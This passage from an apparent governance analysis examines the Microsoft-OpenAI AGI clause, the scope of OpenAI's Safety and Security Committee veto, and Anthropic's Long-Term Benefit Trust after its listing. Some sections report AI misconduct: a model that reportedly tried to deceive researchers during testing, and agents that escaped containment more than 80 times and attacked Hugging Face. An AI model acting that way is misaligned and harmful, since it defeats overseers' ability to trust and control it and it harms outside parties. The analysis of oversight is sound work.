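| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | They end once the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that is sooner | Not announced |
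| Compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work using OpenAI's technology | They apply to work done before OpenAI declares AGI | Not announced |

Willison concluded from the payment wording that the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge agreed. Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had achieved AGI before working out what each side owed. They are right about money and exclusivity.

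The last two rows are less certain. Neither company announced that it had abolished the panel or changed the terms on research. If those terms survive, a verified declaration could still end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods before 2030. OpenAI's description of that category in October included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". A declaration may therefore still determine whether Microsoft has any claim on the models OpenAI keeps to itself, which could well be its most capable. Microsoft's claim on those models is much closer to the clause's original purpose than a revenue share is, and the public has no way to check whether the research terms still apply.

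The companies replaced the AGI trigger for payments with a date and a cap. The rate stays at 20%, according to a source who spoke to CNBC, and PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. PitchBook's analysts argue that OpenAI could not break even in time without the cap. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has obvious reasons to prefer a fixed limit to an argument about what counts as AGI. The cap requires no interpretation, but it is unrelated to what the models can do.

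### Choosing a trigger that stays close to the danger

The Daily Star compares the clause unfavourably with catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass the risk of a disaster to investors. Some of these bonds pay out when a measurement, such as the wind speed at a named weather station, crosses a set level. The parties can settle a claim quickly because the number leaves little to dispute. But a hurricane can flatten a town while the station records a speed just below the threshold, a mismatch that insurers call basis risk.

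The $100 billion test had a severe form of this problem. Wind speed and storm damage tend to rise together, but a company that takes safety seriously may earn less from a model because the model is dangerous. A drafter who wants a number would do better to measure the ability at issue, such as success on a fixed test of cyberattacks. That measure will sometimes be wrong too, so the contract should name someone who can lower the threshold or order a new test when the old one stops tracking the danger.

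Who can start the inquiry matters as much as the test. OpenAI had commercial reasons to declare AGI early and, while it depended on Microsoft's money, to delay declaring it. If the panel could have opened a review whenever a model passed a published threshold, OpenAI could not have avoided one by declining to declare AGI. The panel's members would also have needed terms that neither company could cut short.

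The original clause was also hard to use because its consequence was so large. A single finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended Microsoft's claim on everything OpenAI built at that level, a step almost as drastic as dismissing Altman. A clause that held back one model until someone had checked Microsoft's safeguards would have been far easier to use, and Microsoft would have had less reason to negotiate its removal.

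OpenAI and Microsoft could bargain away the AGI clause because it was in a contract they could amend whenever both saw an advantage. The people it was supposed to protect were not parties to that contract. A safety condition on a partnership is better protected if it is in the company's charter, or if the veto holder must approve any change to it, though this helps only if the veto holder doesn't also need the partner's money.

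## OpenAI's safety and security veto since October 2025

OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent more than a year reviewing the plan, because a charity controlled the company and attorneys general supervise charities. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Several of these concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a part of the nonprofit's board that can block some of the PBC's decisions.

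OpenAI and Microsoft could drop most of the AGI clause whenever both agreed. The new conditions are harder to remove because OpenAI's memorandum with California ends only if the attorney general also consents in writing. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) promised that "safety will be prioritized". The strength of that promise depends on which decisions count as safety decisions, and the memorandum's wording on this varies between paragraphs.

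Under OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, the nonprofit would have lost its say over safety. It would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain, a coalition whose members include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, opposed the restructuring and still considers it a loss for the public. But in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the coalition regards the nonprofit's approval rights over safety and security in the final plan as the most important improvement on the first.

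OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024, before the restructuring, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and Sam Altman was a member. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later and now chairs it.

### How far each power reaches

The table sets out the main provisions, with the paragraph numbers of the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General.

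| Provision | Who holds or must obey it | Effect | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule (8) | Directors of the PBC and members of the SSC | They may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' money | Safety and security "issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" |
| Approval right (9) | SSC | It can approve or block | PBC actions "relating to safety and security as described above" |
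| Mitigation power (11) | SSC | It can order the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release | No separate scope; the one example is release |
| Corporate approvals (7) | The nonprofit | It can approve or block | Six listed actions, such as a sale of material assets |
| Notice duties (11 and 19) | The nonprofit, towards California's attorney general | It must give advance notice | Material changes to the SSC's authority; changes of control, mission, special share rights or headquarters |

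The mission-only rule has the widest scope. It applies to any safety or security issue connected with the OpenAI enterprise, which could include a payroll data leak. For these issues, it replaces the balancing of profit against other interests that PBC directors normally do. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule only for not explicitly covering other matters where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

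But the rule doesn't block anything by itself. It binds directors, so it doesn't cover an engineer's or executive's decision to keep a risky test running unless the question reaches the board. It also requires directors to serve OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, which is not quite the same as putting safety first. A director could honestly believe that releasing a slightly risky medical model this month would benefit humanity more than waiting until spring.

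Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed every reference to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax form. This probably doesn't change what directors must consider, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and required that text to stay as it was when the restructuring took effect.

The SSC's approval right is narrower. The words "as described above" refer to a sentence about overseeing "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, so the right does not cover the payroll leak, which has nothing to do with models. It is less clear whether the SSC must approve individual decisions or only the processes for making them. Suppose OpenAI requires two people to sign off before anyone copies a model's weights. Abolishing that requirement would change a security practice, so the SSC should have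 to approve it. Waiving it once, for an engineer fixing a fault at midnight, is also an action relating to security, but management could say that the practice has not changed.

The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" (the restructuring). In early 2025, OpenAI described the SSC as a body that could delay major releases. Management could argue that the SSC had only ever approved releases, so it can only approve releases now. The SSC could answer that "consistent with" describes how firmly it can refuse, and that the words about development and deployment determine which decisions the right covers. The SSC's reading seems better, since the word "development" would otherwise add very little, but it is hard to be confident without knowing what the earlier practice was.

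OpenAI's own risk thresholds do not bind the SSC, so it can order mitigation even when a model has passed the company's tests. Its power to order mitigation is strongest here, where a company would be most tempted to narrow it. It is unclear whether the SSC can halt anything other than a release. The memorandum lets it require measures "up to and including" halting a release. If that is the most drastic measure allowed, the SSC may not be able to cancel a six-month training run, though it could probably pause one dangerous test overnight.

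Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. The summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is slightly broader in places. It extends the mission-only rule to issues related to the enterprise "and its technology" and calls the SSC a "critical decision maker", but it omits the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. These differences probably mean little, because Delaware's full statement, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, gives the mission-only rule in the same words as California's. Not For Private Gain also cites that statement for the approval right. A lawyer arguing for a wide scope might still find the summary useful, though much would depend on how Delaware's courts treat vetoes.

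The nonprofit's six corporate approvals do not mention safety, but they help keep the other powers in place. For example, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend the charter article that states its public benefit. According to Not For Private Gain, that article also contains the mission-only rule, so shareholders cannot delete the rule without the nonprofit's agreement. The PBC also needs approval to change its governance guidelines, issue more of the special shares through which the nonprofit appoints directors, or amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of those shares.

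The SSC's approval right has weaker protection, because it is in a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit, and almost the same people sit on both boards. Both organizations must send California the contract and any material amendment "promptly", which could mean after the amendment has taken effect. The nonprofit must give the state advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice. It requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit can consent to moving either headquarters out of California.

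### What outsiders cannot read

Two unpublished documents would probably answer most of these questions. One is a written consent of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024, which sets out the SSC's authority. The other is the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. California's attorney general was due to receive the contract, so at least one official outside OpenAI should know what it covers. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) points out, however, that OpenAI has revealed nothing about this right, including whether it is still in place.

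According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) provides "governance over the safety and security practices of all of OpenAI". The SSC's role therefore extends to the public benefit corporation (PBC), but "governance" could mean anything from approving every training run to reading a quarterly report.

The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Not For Private Gain coalition asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain how it interprets "safety and security" and how the SSC has used its authority. OpenAI had published no report when the coalition wrote in September 2026, and it seems not to have published one by early December, more than a month after the first anniversary of the restructuring. The memorandum does not give a date for the first report, so OpenAI may not accept that it is late.

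A stock market listing might make more information public. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that the coalition cites. Companies that sell shares to the American public generally have to file their charters and their most important contracts with the securities regulator. If OpenAI's lawyers decided that the SSC's contract was important enough to file, anyone could read it. The coalition also wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's rights would survive a listing.

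### Applying the text to the four decisions

The memorandum clearly covers model release. Its description of the SSC's work includes deployment, and the only measure it names is halting a release. But it defines neither "release" nor "deployment", so the old dispute over GPT-4 Turbo could recur with any update to an approved model. A limited launch to 20 chosen customers is surely deployment, even if OpenAI calls it something else. Internal deployment is less clearly covered. It should fall within the approval right, because a model that OpenAI's own staff are using is either in development or deployed, but it fits less easily within a power to halt a "release".

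There is a strong argument that the SSC's power covers the security of model weights. The phrase that defines that power includes "security", and preventing theft of the model is probably the most important security practice in model development. If OpenAI proposed to loosen its controls on who can copy weights, the SSC could reasonably demand a vote. It would have a weaker claim over the size of the security team or the choice of a contractor, which management would call ordinary business decisions. Much of the protection of weights depends on such decisions, and the SSC would see few of them unless it asked.

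The memorandum does not mention compute. A training run is part of model development, so the SSC could claim that a run its members thought dangerous needs its approval. That claim is reasonable when the objection concerns the run itself, for instance because the test environment cannot contain the model. In August 2026, OpenAI paused a significant number of training and testing jobs connected with Astra, its most capable model, until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain attributes these steps to the company and does not mention any role for the SSC, but decisions like these fit the words "safety and security" in "model development" fairly well.

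The memorandum does not appear to cover buying computing power or dividing it between products and research. About two months after signing it, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year. Nothing in the memorandum clearly required OpenAI to send that contract to the SSC. *OpenAI Report Card* objects to the contract because Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Conflict-of-interest rules would address that problem better than a safety veto, though a conflicted director may also be a poor judge of safety.

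Partnerships as such are not covered either, though parts of them may be. If a contract lets a customer use a model with fewer safeguards, the SSC could argue that approving the contract means approving the terms of a deployment. That argument might extend to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The SSC oversees the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates", which would not include an independent partner. So it might be able to stop OpenAI from handing over a model, but it could do little about what the partner did with the model afterwards, except through any rights OpenAI had kept in the contract.

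The nonprofit has a separate veto over a few large deals. The PBC needs its approval to sell material assets or to carry out what the memorandum calls a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in investors' contracts usually means a merger or sale of the company. An ordinary licence to use OpenAI's models is neither, even if it is worth billions. Giving the SSC control over when weights leave the company would have required a separate clause, which the memorandum does not contain.

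### What the SSC has done with its power

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions, the SSC asked for information or more data before its final review, and answering those requests delayed the model. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back when the SSC used its authority.

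This is modestly good news for safety vetoes. The Deployment Safety Board struggled to get Microsoft and Altman to respect its reviews, whereas management seems to have accepted the SSC's. The delays that followed requests for data suggest that the SSC can affect a release without refusing it. If a model cannot launch until the SSC finishes its review, staff have a strong reason to get any missing test results it asks about.

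In the passage the coalition quotes, Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. The SSC existed before the restructuring, so some of the delays may have happened under the old arrangements. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the SSC, or that the SSC has only asked for things management was willing to give. Every example concerned the timing of a release, and there is no public record of the SSC using its power over weights, compute or a partnership.

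OpenAI's best-known decision not to release a model came in September 2026, when it called off GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was a planned successor to Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had described as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the new model had failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive researchers during testing. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to OpenAI. The company may have acted alone, or it may have known that the SSC would refuse, so the case doesn't settle whether the veto had any effect. A veto can work well for years without being used, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it is working.

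### The people who hold it

In the first months after the restructuring, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The memorandum bars only the SSC's chair from being a director of the PBC. Other SSC members may sit on the PBC's board, so they may have to review for the nonprofit an action they already approved for the company.

The mission-only rule is meant to remove this conflict by making directors apply the same test on safety whichever board they are sitting on. But a director who has heard for months that a launch must beat a competitor's may find that the mission also favours an early launch. Not For Private Gain argued that keeping the two roles apart would be difficult even for conscientious directors, and urged the attorneys general to require records, made at the time, of how the SSC reached important decisions. Without such records,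 it would be very hard to prove that a director had considered money in a safety decision.

Many of the directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to do well. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors then on the nonprofit's board had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The nonprofit also has a financial interest, because it holds a large block of the PBC's shares and will receive more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this could encourage the SSC to favour speed.

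Shareholders' one direct way to apply pressure is to remove directors of the PBC. According to the coalition's reading of the charter, this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Fortune put the nonprofit's stake at 26% after the restructuring, so if the nonprofit opposed a removal, the other shareholders would have to cast about nine-tenths of their votes in favour. A removed director would also keep any seat on the nonprofit's board, and with it a place on the SSC. Capture through shared directors and shared interests is a more realistic danger than investors removing directors.

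The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He later founded a nonprofit alignment research group and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that he would join the SSC and attend the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

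*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, made at the last minute. The complaint about timing is odd, because by the paper's own rough count OpenAI finished about six weeks early. The complaint about the bare minimum is numerically fair, since nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. But expertise matters more than numbers on a small committee, and Christiano can understand a safety evaluation without relying on the company to explain it. It would be more worrying if he and Kolter agreed that a model was dangerous and the other members outvoted them. The memorandum does not give the SSC's membership or voting rules, which determine whether that could happen.

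The SSC's members may also have too little help, since they are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and it had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff worked on overseeing the PBC. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the coalition may be reading too much into the remark. Still, it was an unhelpful way for the chair to describe a nonprofit whose job includes overseeing the PBC's work on safety.

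The memorandum already contains a remedy for this shortage. The PBC must give the nonprofit the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including employees, research and AI models, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could presumably use this right to obtain a few dozen full-time evaluators and enough compute to run its own tests. If it has no staff, the nonprofit's board either hasn't asked for any or hasn't made the request public. Most of the board's members also run the PBC, so this power may be weakening because they are too comfortable to use it.

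OpenAI does not seem to have answered the coalition's criticisms directly. The closest it came was when the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment. The Foundation wrote that its governance was "stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" and credited the two attorneys general with strengthening the governance framework. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint about independence, but it does not address what the SSC can approve or who helps it decide.

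### The July 2026 incident and California's lawsuit

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The harm occurred before any release decision, so the SSC could not have prevented it by reviewing only finished products.

What the SSC knew or did beforehand is not public. OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures to contain the agents. Staff had noticed suspicious activity in June and advised that it did not need to be stopped. They also resumed cyber tests in July, three days after the agents had crashed an internal server. The SSC should have had a chance to refuse the restart if the approval right is read widely enough to make it an action relating to safety in model development. Under a narrower reading,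 it was an operational decision for the research team.

Even the wide reading would have helped only if someone had told the SSC what had happened. Under the memorandum, its chair, Kolter, receives any safety and security information that the PBC's board receives, so management cannot brief the board and leave him out. But the memorandum gives him nothing that the board has not been told, and staff who do not recognise a problem will not report it to either. A duty to report every loss-of-control incident to the SSC within, say, two days would help more in such a case than a broader definition of "safety".

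Not For Private Gain cites the incident as evidence that the PBC may be breaking the mission-only rule. This argument is weak because directors can consider only the mission and still oversee a badly run test, and there is no evidence that the decision to continue testing ever reached them. The coalition has a better case for asking what OpenAI told the SSC and when, since the answer would show whether the SSC's powers extend in practice to the period before release.

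California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards, and obstructed the investigation. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

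The state does not appear to be relying on the memorandum. It is suing under California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, and the opening paragraphs of the complaint, which outline its case, mention neither the memorandum nor the SSC. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes a case about deceptive safety claims and danger to the public.

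A prosecutor has good reasons to prefer those laws. The memorandum lets the SSC order mitigation but does not require it to do so in any given case, so the state would struggle to show that failing to halt a test was a breach. The mission-only rule concerns what directors had in mind, which is difficult to prove. A misleading public statement is much easier to establish, because the state can compare it with what the company was doing. The unfair competition law also provides for civil penalties, while the memorandum sets none.

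The state has sued both the nonprofit and the PBC, and the complaint refers to them together as "OpenAI". The nonprofit, which was supposed to check the company, is therefore its co-defendant. This could make the SSC's members more cautious about approving risky tests, since their own organisation may have to pay if something goes wrong. It could also make them more reluctant to write down their doubts, because the records might end up in court.

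Private groups have taken the same legal route. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, co-wrote the Not For Private Gain coalition's assessments of the restructuring.

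California could still enforce the memorandum separately. Disputes about it go to the superior court in San Francisco, where the state filed its November suit. The attorney general kept all other rights and, as charity regulator, could also argue that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duties if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But in the present case, a judge could find that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance and order the company to contain its agents without deciding whether the tests needed the SSC's approval.

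## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a group of up to five outsiders with no financial stake in the company, who elect and remove a majority of its directors. The trustees therefore choose most of the people who oversee a model's release, but they have no vote on the release itself. Anthropic has no committee with an approval right like the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) holds.

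When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it kept the trust but gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most other matters put to stockholders. The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Investors previously had a large part in that decision, but the founders and employees together may now be able to make it on their own.

### Why Anthropic built a trust

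Anthropic's first investment agreements, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, lawyers and academics looked for weaknesses in the plan, and the company then turned the committee into a trust.

When Anthropic announced the trust, it justified it in terms of externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who are not part of it. Customers and suppliers can demand better terms if a deal puts them at risk, but the general public has no contract to negotiate with an AI company, and Anthropic thought AI could do the public unusually great harm. PBC status allows directors to consider that harm but leaves them answerable only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes for directors and no financial interest in the share price.

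Anthropic did not expect the trust to get involved in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It said the trust could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders have good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models against theft by states, even if a competitor might launch first. So Anthropic had both model release and the security of weights in mind from the start, but expected the trustees to influence decisions about them through directors.

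This avoids much of the trouble over scope. Directors vote on whatever comes before the board, so a director elected by the trust can object to a data-centre contract without first proving that it is a "safety" matter. The disadvantage is that these directors and the trustees have to consider many things besides safety. The trust's legal purpose is to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. A trustee could therefore properly accept a slightly risky release because a long delay would badly hurt the company. Members of OpenAI's SSC, by contrast, are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety issues.

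### Who votes for what

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes five classes of stock. The table combines this description with figures from the final prospectus, as reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
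| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, and the founders and others who own ordinary shares | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

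Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), filed a week later, changed little about this. It describes the classes the same way, except that the company would authorise the employees' class just before the offering closed instead of when it closed.

The founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote, and the trust's four seats are a majority of the board. The founders can pass or block an ordinary shareholder resolution on their own, and the trust has no vote on it. But the founders cannot use their shares to elect or remove the trust's four directors. Members of the public who bought Class A shares control neither the shareholder vote nor those four seats. Anthropic warned them in the S-1 that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,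 Elon Musk*.

The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, and his figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Issuing more stock does not dilute the 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

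The trust's share has no expiry date, so its influence should grow as the founders leave. Until then, the founders have a strong position even without a board majority, because two of them run the company and provide most of the board's information.

The structure does limit the influence of big partners. Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts that govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. A partner with such a contract may be able to pressure the company without a vote, though Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that anyone has used them this way.

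### How firm the trust's majority is

The trust took a long time to get a majority on the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, explains that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three. The last step depended on a date or on how much money Anthropic had raised. The company raised money so quickly that the trust reached this step in November 2024, two and a half years before the deadline in the charter.

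Directors appointed by the trust did not form a majority of the board until 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was joining. They lost it in May, when Jay Kreps gave up one of the trust's four seats. The seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that also records his departure. While it was empty, the trust's appointees were three of the six serving directors.

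Under the charter Anthropic adopted in September, the chief executive breaks a tied board vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. So if the trust's three directors had opposed a release that summer or autumn and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could probably have decided the matter. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, said in an online discussion that the trust "kinda" elects a majority of the board.

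The S-1 does not remove this problem, because it describes the trust's directors as a majority of the *authorized* members of the board, and an authorized seat can be vacant. Zinner reports that, under the final prospectus, filling one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If anyone who might side with management holds that approval, the trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats.

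One older weakness seems to be gone. The March 2025 charter allowed certain matters to require the vote of either the investors' own director or at least 61% of the directors. On a board of seven, 61% means five people, one more than the trust elects. A private agreement with investors listed the matters, so outsiders could not tell whether they included, say, dismissing the chief executive. loops found no such rule in the September 2026 charter, though the private agreement may still have given the investors' director some powers.

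Control of the trust matters as much as control of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. They must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors on that committee, but the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic, which has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it does give management a chance to lobby against a trustee it doesn't want.

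By October 2026, Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, was the only original trustee left of five. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC, left in April 2024. In October one of the five seats was vacant, and the other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on security.

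The trustees are serious people, and it is hard to imagine an Anthropic employee intimidating Bernanke. But none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the trust's areas of expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also followed Altman's dismissal closely, thinks that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

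The trust works through appointments, so to pick a director who would stop a dangerous training run, the trustees need to know what one looks like, or whom to ask. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have appointed both. Narasimhan has experience getting new medicines through strict regulation, which may transfer quite well to AI, but neither man is an AI specialist.

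### What the trust can block or hear about

*The Wall Street Journal* described the trust as able to block important company decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) is a German version of that report. The description could mean that the trust has a list of actions that need its consent, or only that it can stop a decision by getting its directors to vote against it.

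The S-1 better supports the second meaning. According to its cover page, the trust's share carries the power to elect and remove directors and does not "otherwise have voting rights with respect to matters submitted to stockholders generally". The word "generally" leaves room for a separate vote on something that affects only the trust, but the clause as a whole makes a broad veto over the business unlikely. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees any authority to manage daily operations or set strategy.

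| Matter | What the trust can do |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | Elect and remove four of the seven directors, with an extra approval needed for one seat |
| Turning the trust's own share into ordinary stock | Refuse consent, under the September 2026 charter |
| Transferring a sufficiently capable model | Receive advance notice, under the same charter |
| Transferring a majority of the company's shares | Receive advance notice, under the same charter |
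| Releasing a model, security spending, use of compute, ordinary partnerships | Advise the board and management, and act through its directors |

The only approval right in the table protects the trust's own position. When Anthropic announced the trust, it called the notice clauses "protective provisions", but they only require the company to notify the trust of an action. The term is a little misleading, because investors normally use it for a right to vote on an action or veto it.

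The trustees' right to notice before a model transfer is still useful. It covers a situation close to the one in which OpenAI's early arrangements failed, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. If Anthropic wanted to put a powerful new model on a partner's own servers, the trustees would hear about it while they could still object. Much would then depend on the charter's test of whether a model is "sufficiently capable" and on who applies it.

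This clause does not require Anthropic to give notice of every model launch. When Anthropic opens a model to customers, the weights normally stay on servers that it controls or rents, so a launch probably does not count as a transfer. The clause also does not help with a dangerous model that Anthropic keeps for its own staff.

After receiving notice, the trustees would have to work quickly. They could ask the directors they had elected to vote against the transfer. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to remove them, find replacements willing to serve at once and get the new board to meet. An earlier charter gave the trust five calendar days to act before a sale of shares with half or more of the votes, which is little time to recruit a director. The threat of removal might be enough, but only if the directors believed that the trustees had replacements ready. They might doubt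 it, because the trust had just left one of its seats empty for at least four months.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic said from the beginning that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, writing that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such things right on the first try. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, because the stakes would be higher and Anthropic would know more about how well the trust worked.

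Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, thought that this could make the trust worthless. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He then obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* sets out what he found, including thresholds that had not been public before.

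Until November 2025, one way for stockholders to approve a charter change affecting the trust was by separate majorities, including majorities of the founders' voting shares and of the shares from the company's first large investment round. The thresholds then rose, and stockholders needed either 85% of all the voting stock or a combination of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first-round shares and 75% of the other investors' voting shares. The charter Stein-Perlman read also required three-quarters of the directors to agree, so once the trust had elected a majority of the board, those directors could block such a change.

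These terms were much stronger than Stein-Perlman had feared. Investors could not use the second route without the founders, and Amazon and Google could not help with either route because they held no voting shares. He thought it mildly good news that there was nothing worse, but he kept most of his concerns because the trust agreement was still secret and might contain an easier way. Two years later, loops reached a similar view of the September 2026 charter. The charter gave stockholders no way to convert the trust's share against the trustees' wishes, so loops inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement.

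The public listing changed who votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic had asked its stockholders to approve the founders' special share. First-round and later investors no longer appear as separate voting groups among the classes in the S-1. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. That fits the description of Class E, which gives employees no share of profits and a vote only on limited matters.

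| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 75% of their shares needed on one route | Hold 50.1% of the general vote; can overrule the trust with the employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Employees | No separate class | Vote through Class E |
| Financial investors | Separate votes by first-round and later investors, on the same route | Share 49.9% of the general vote with other Class A holders |
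| Amazon and Google | No votes | No general votes |

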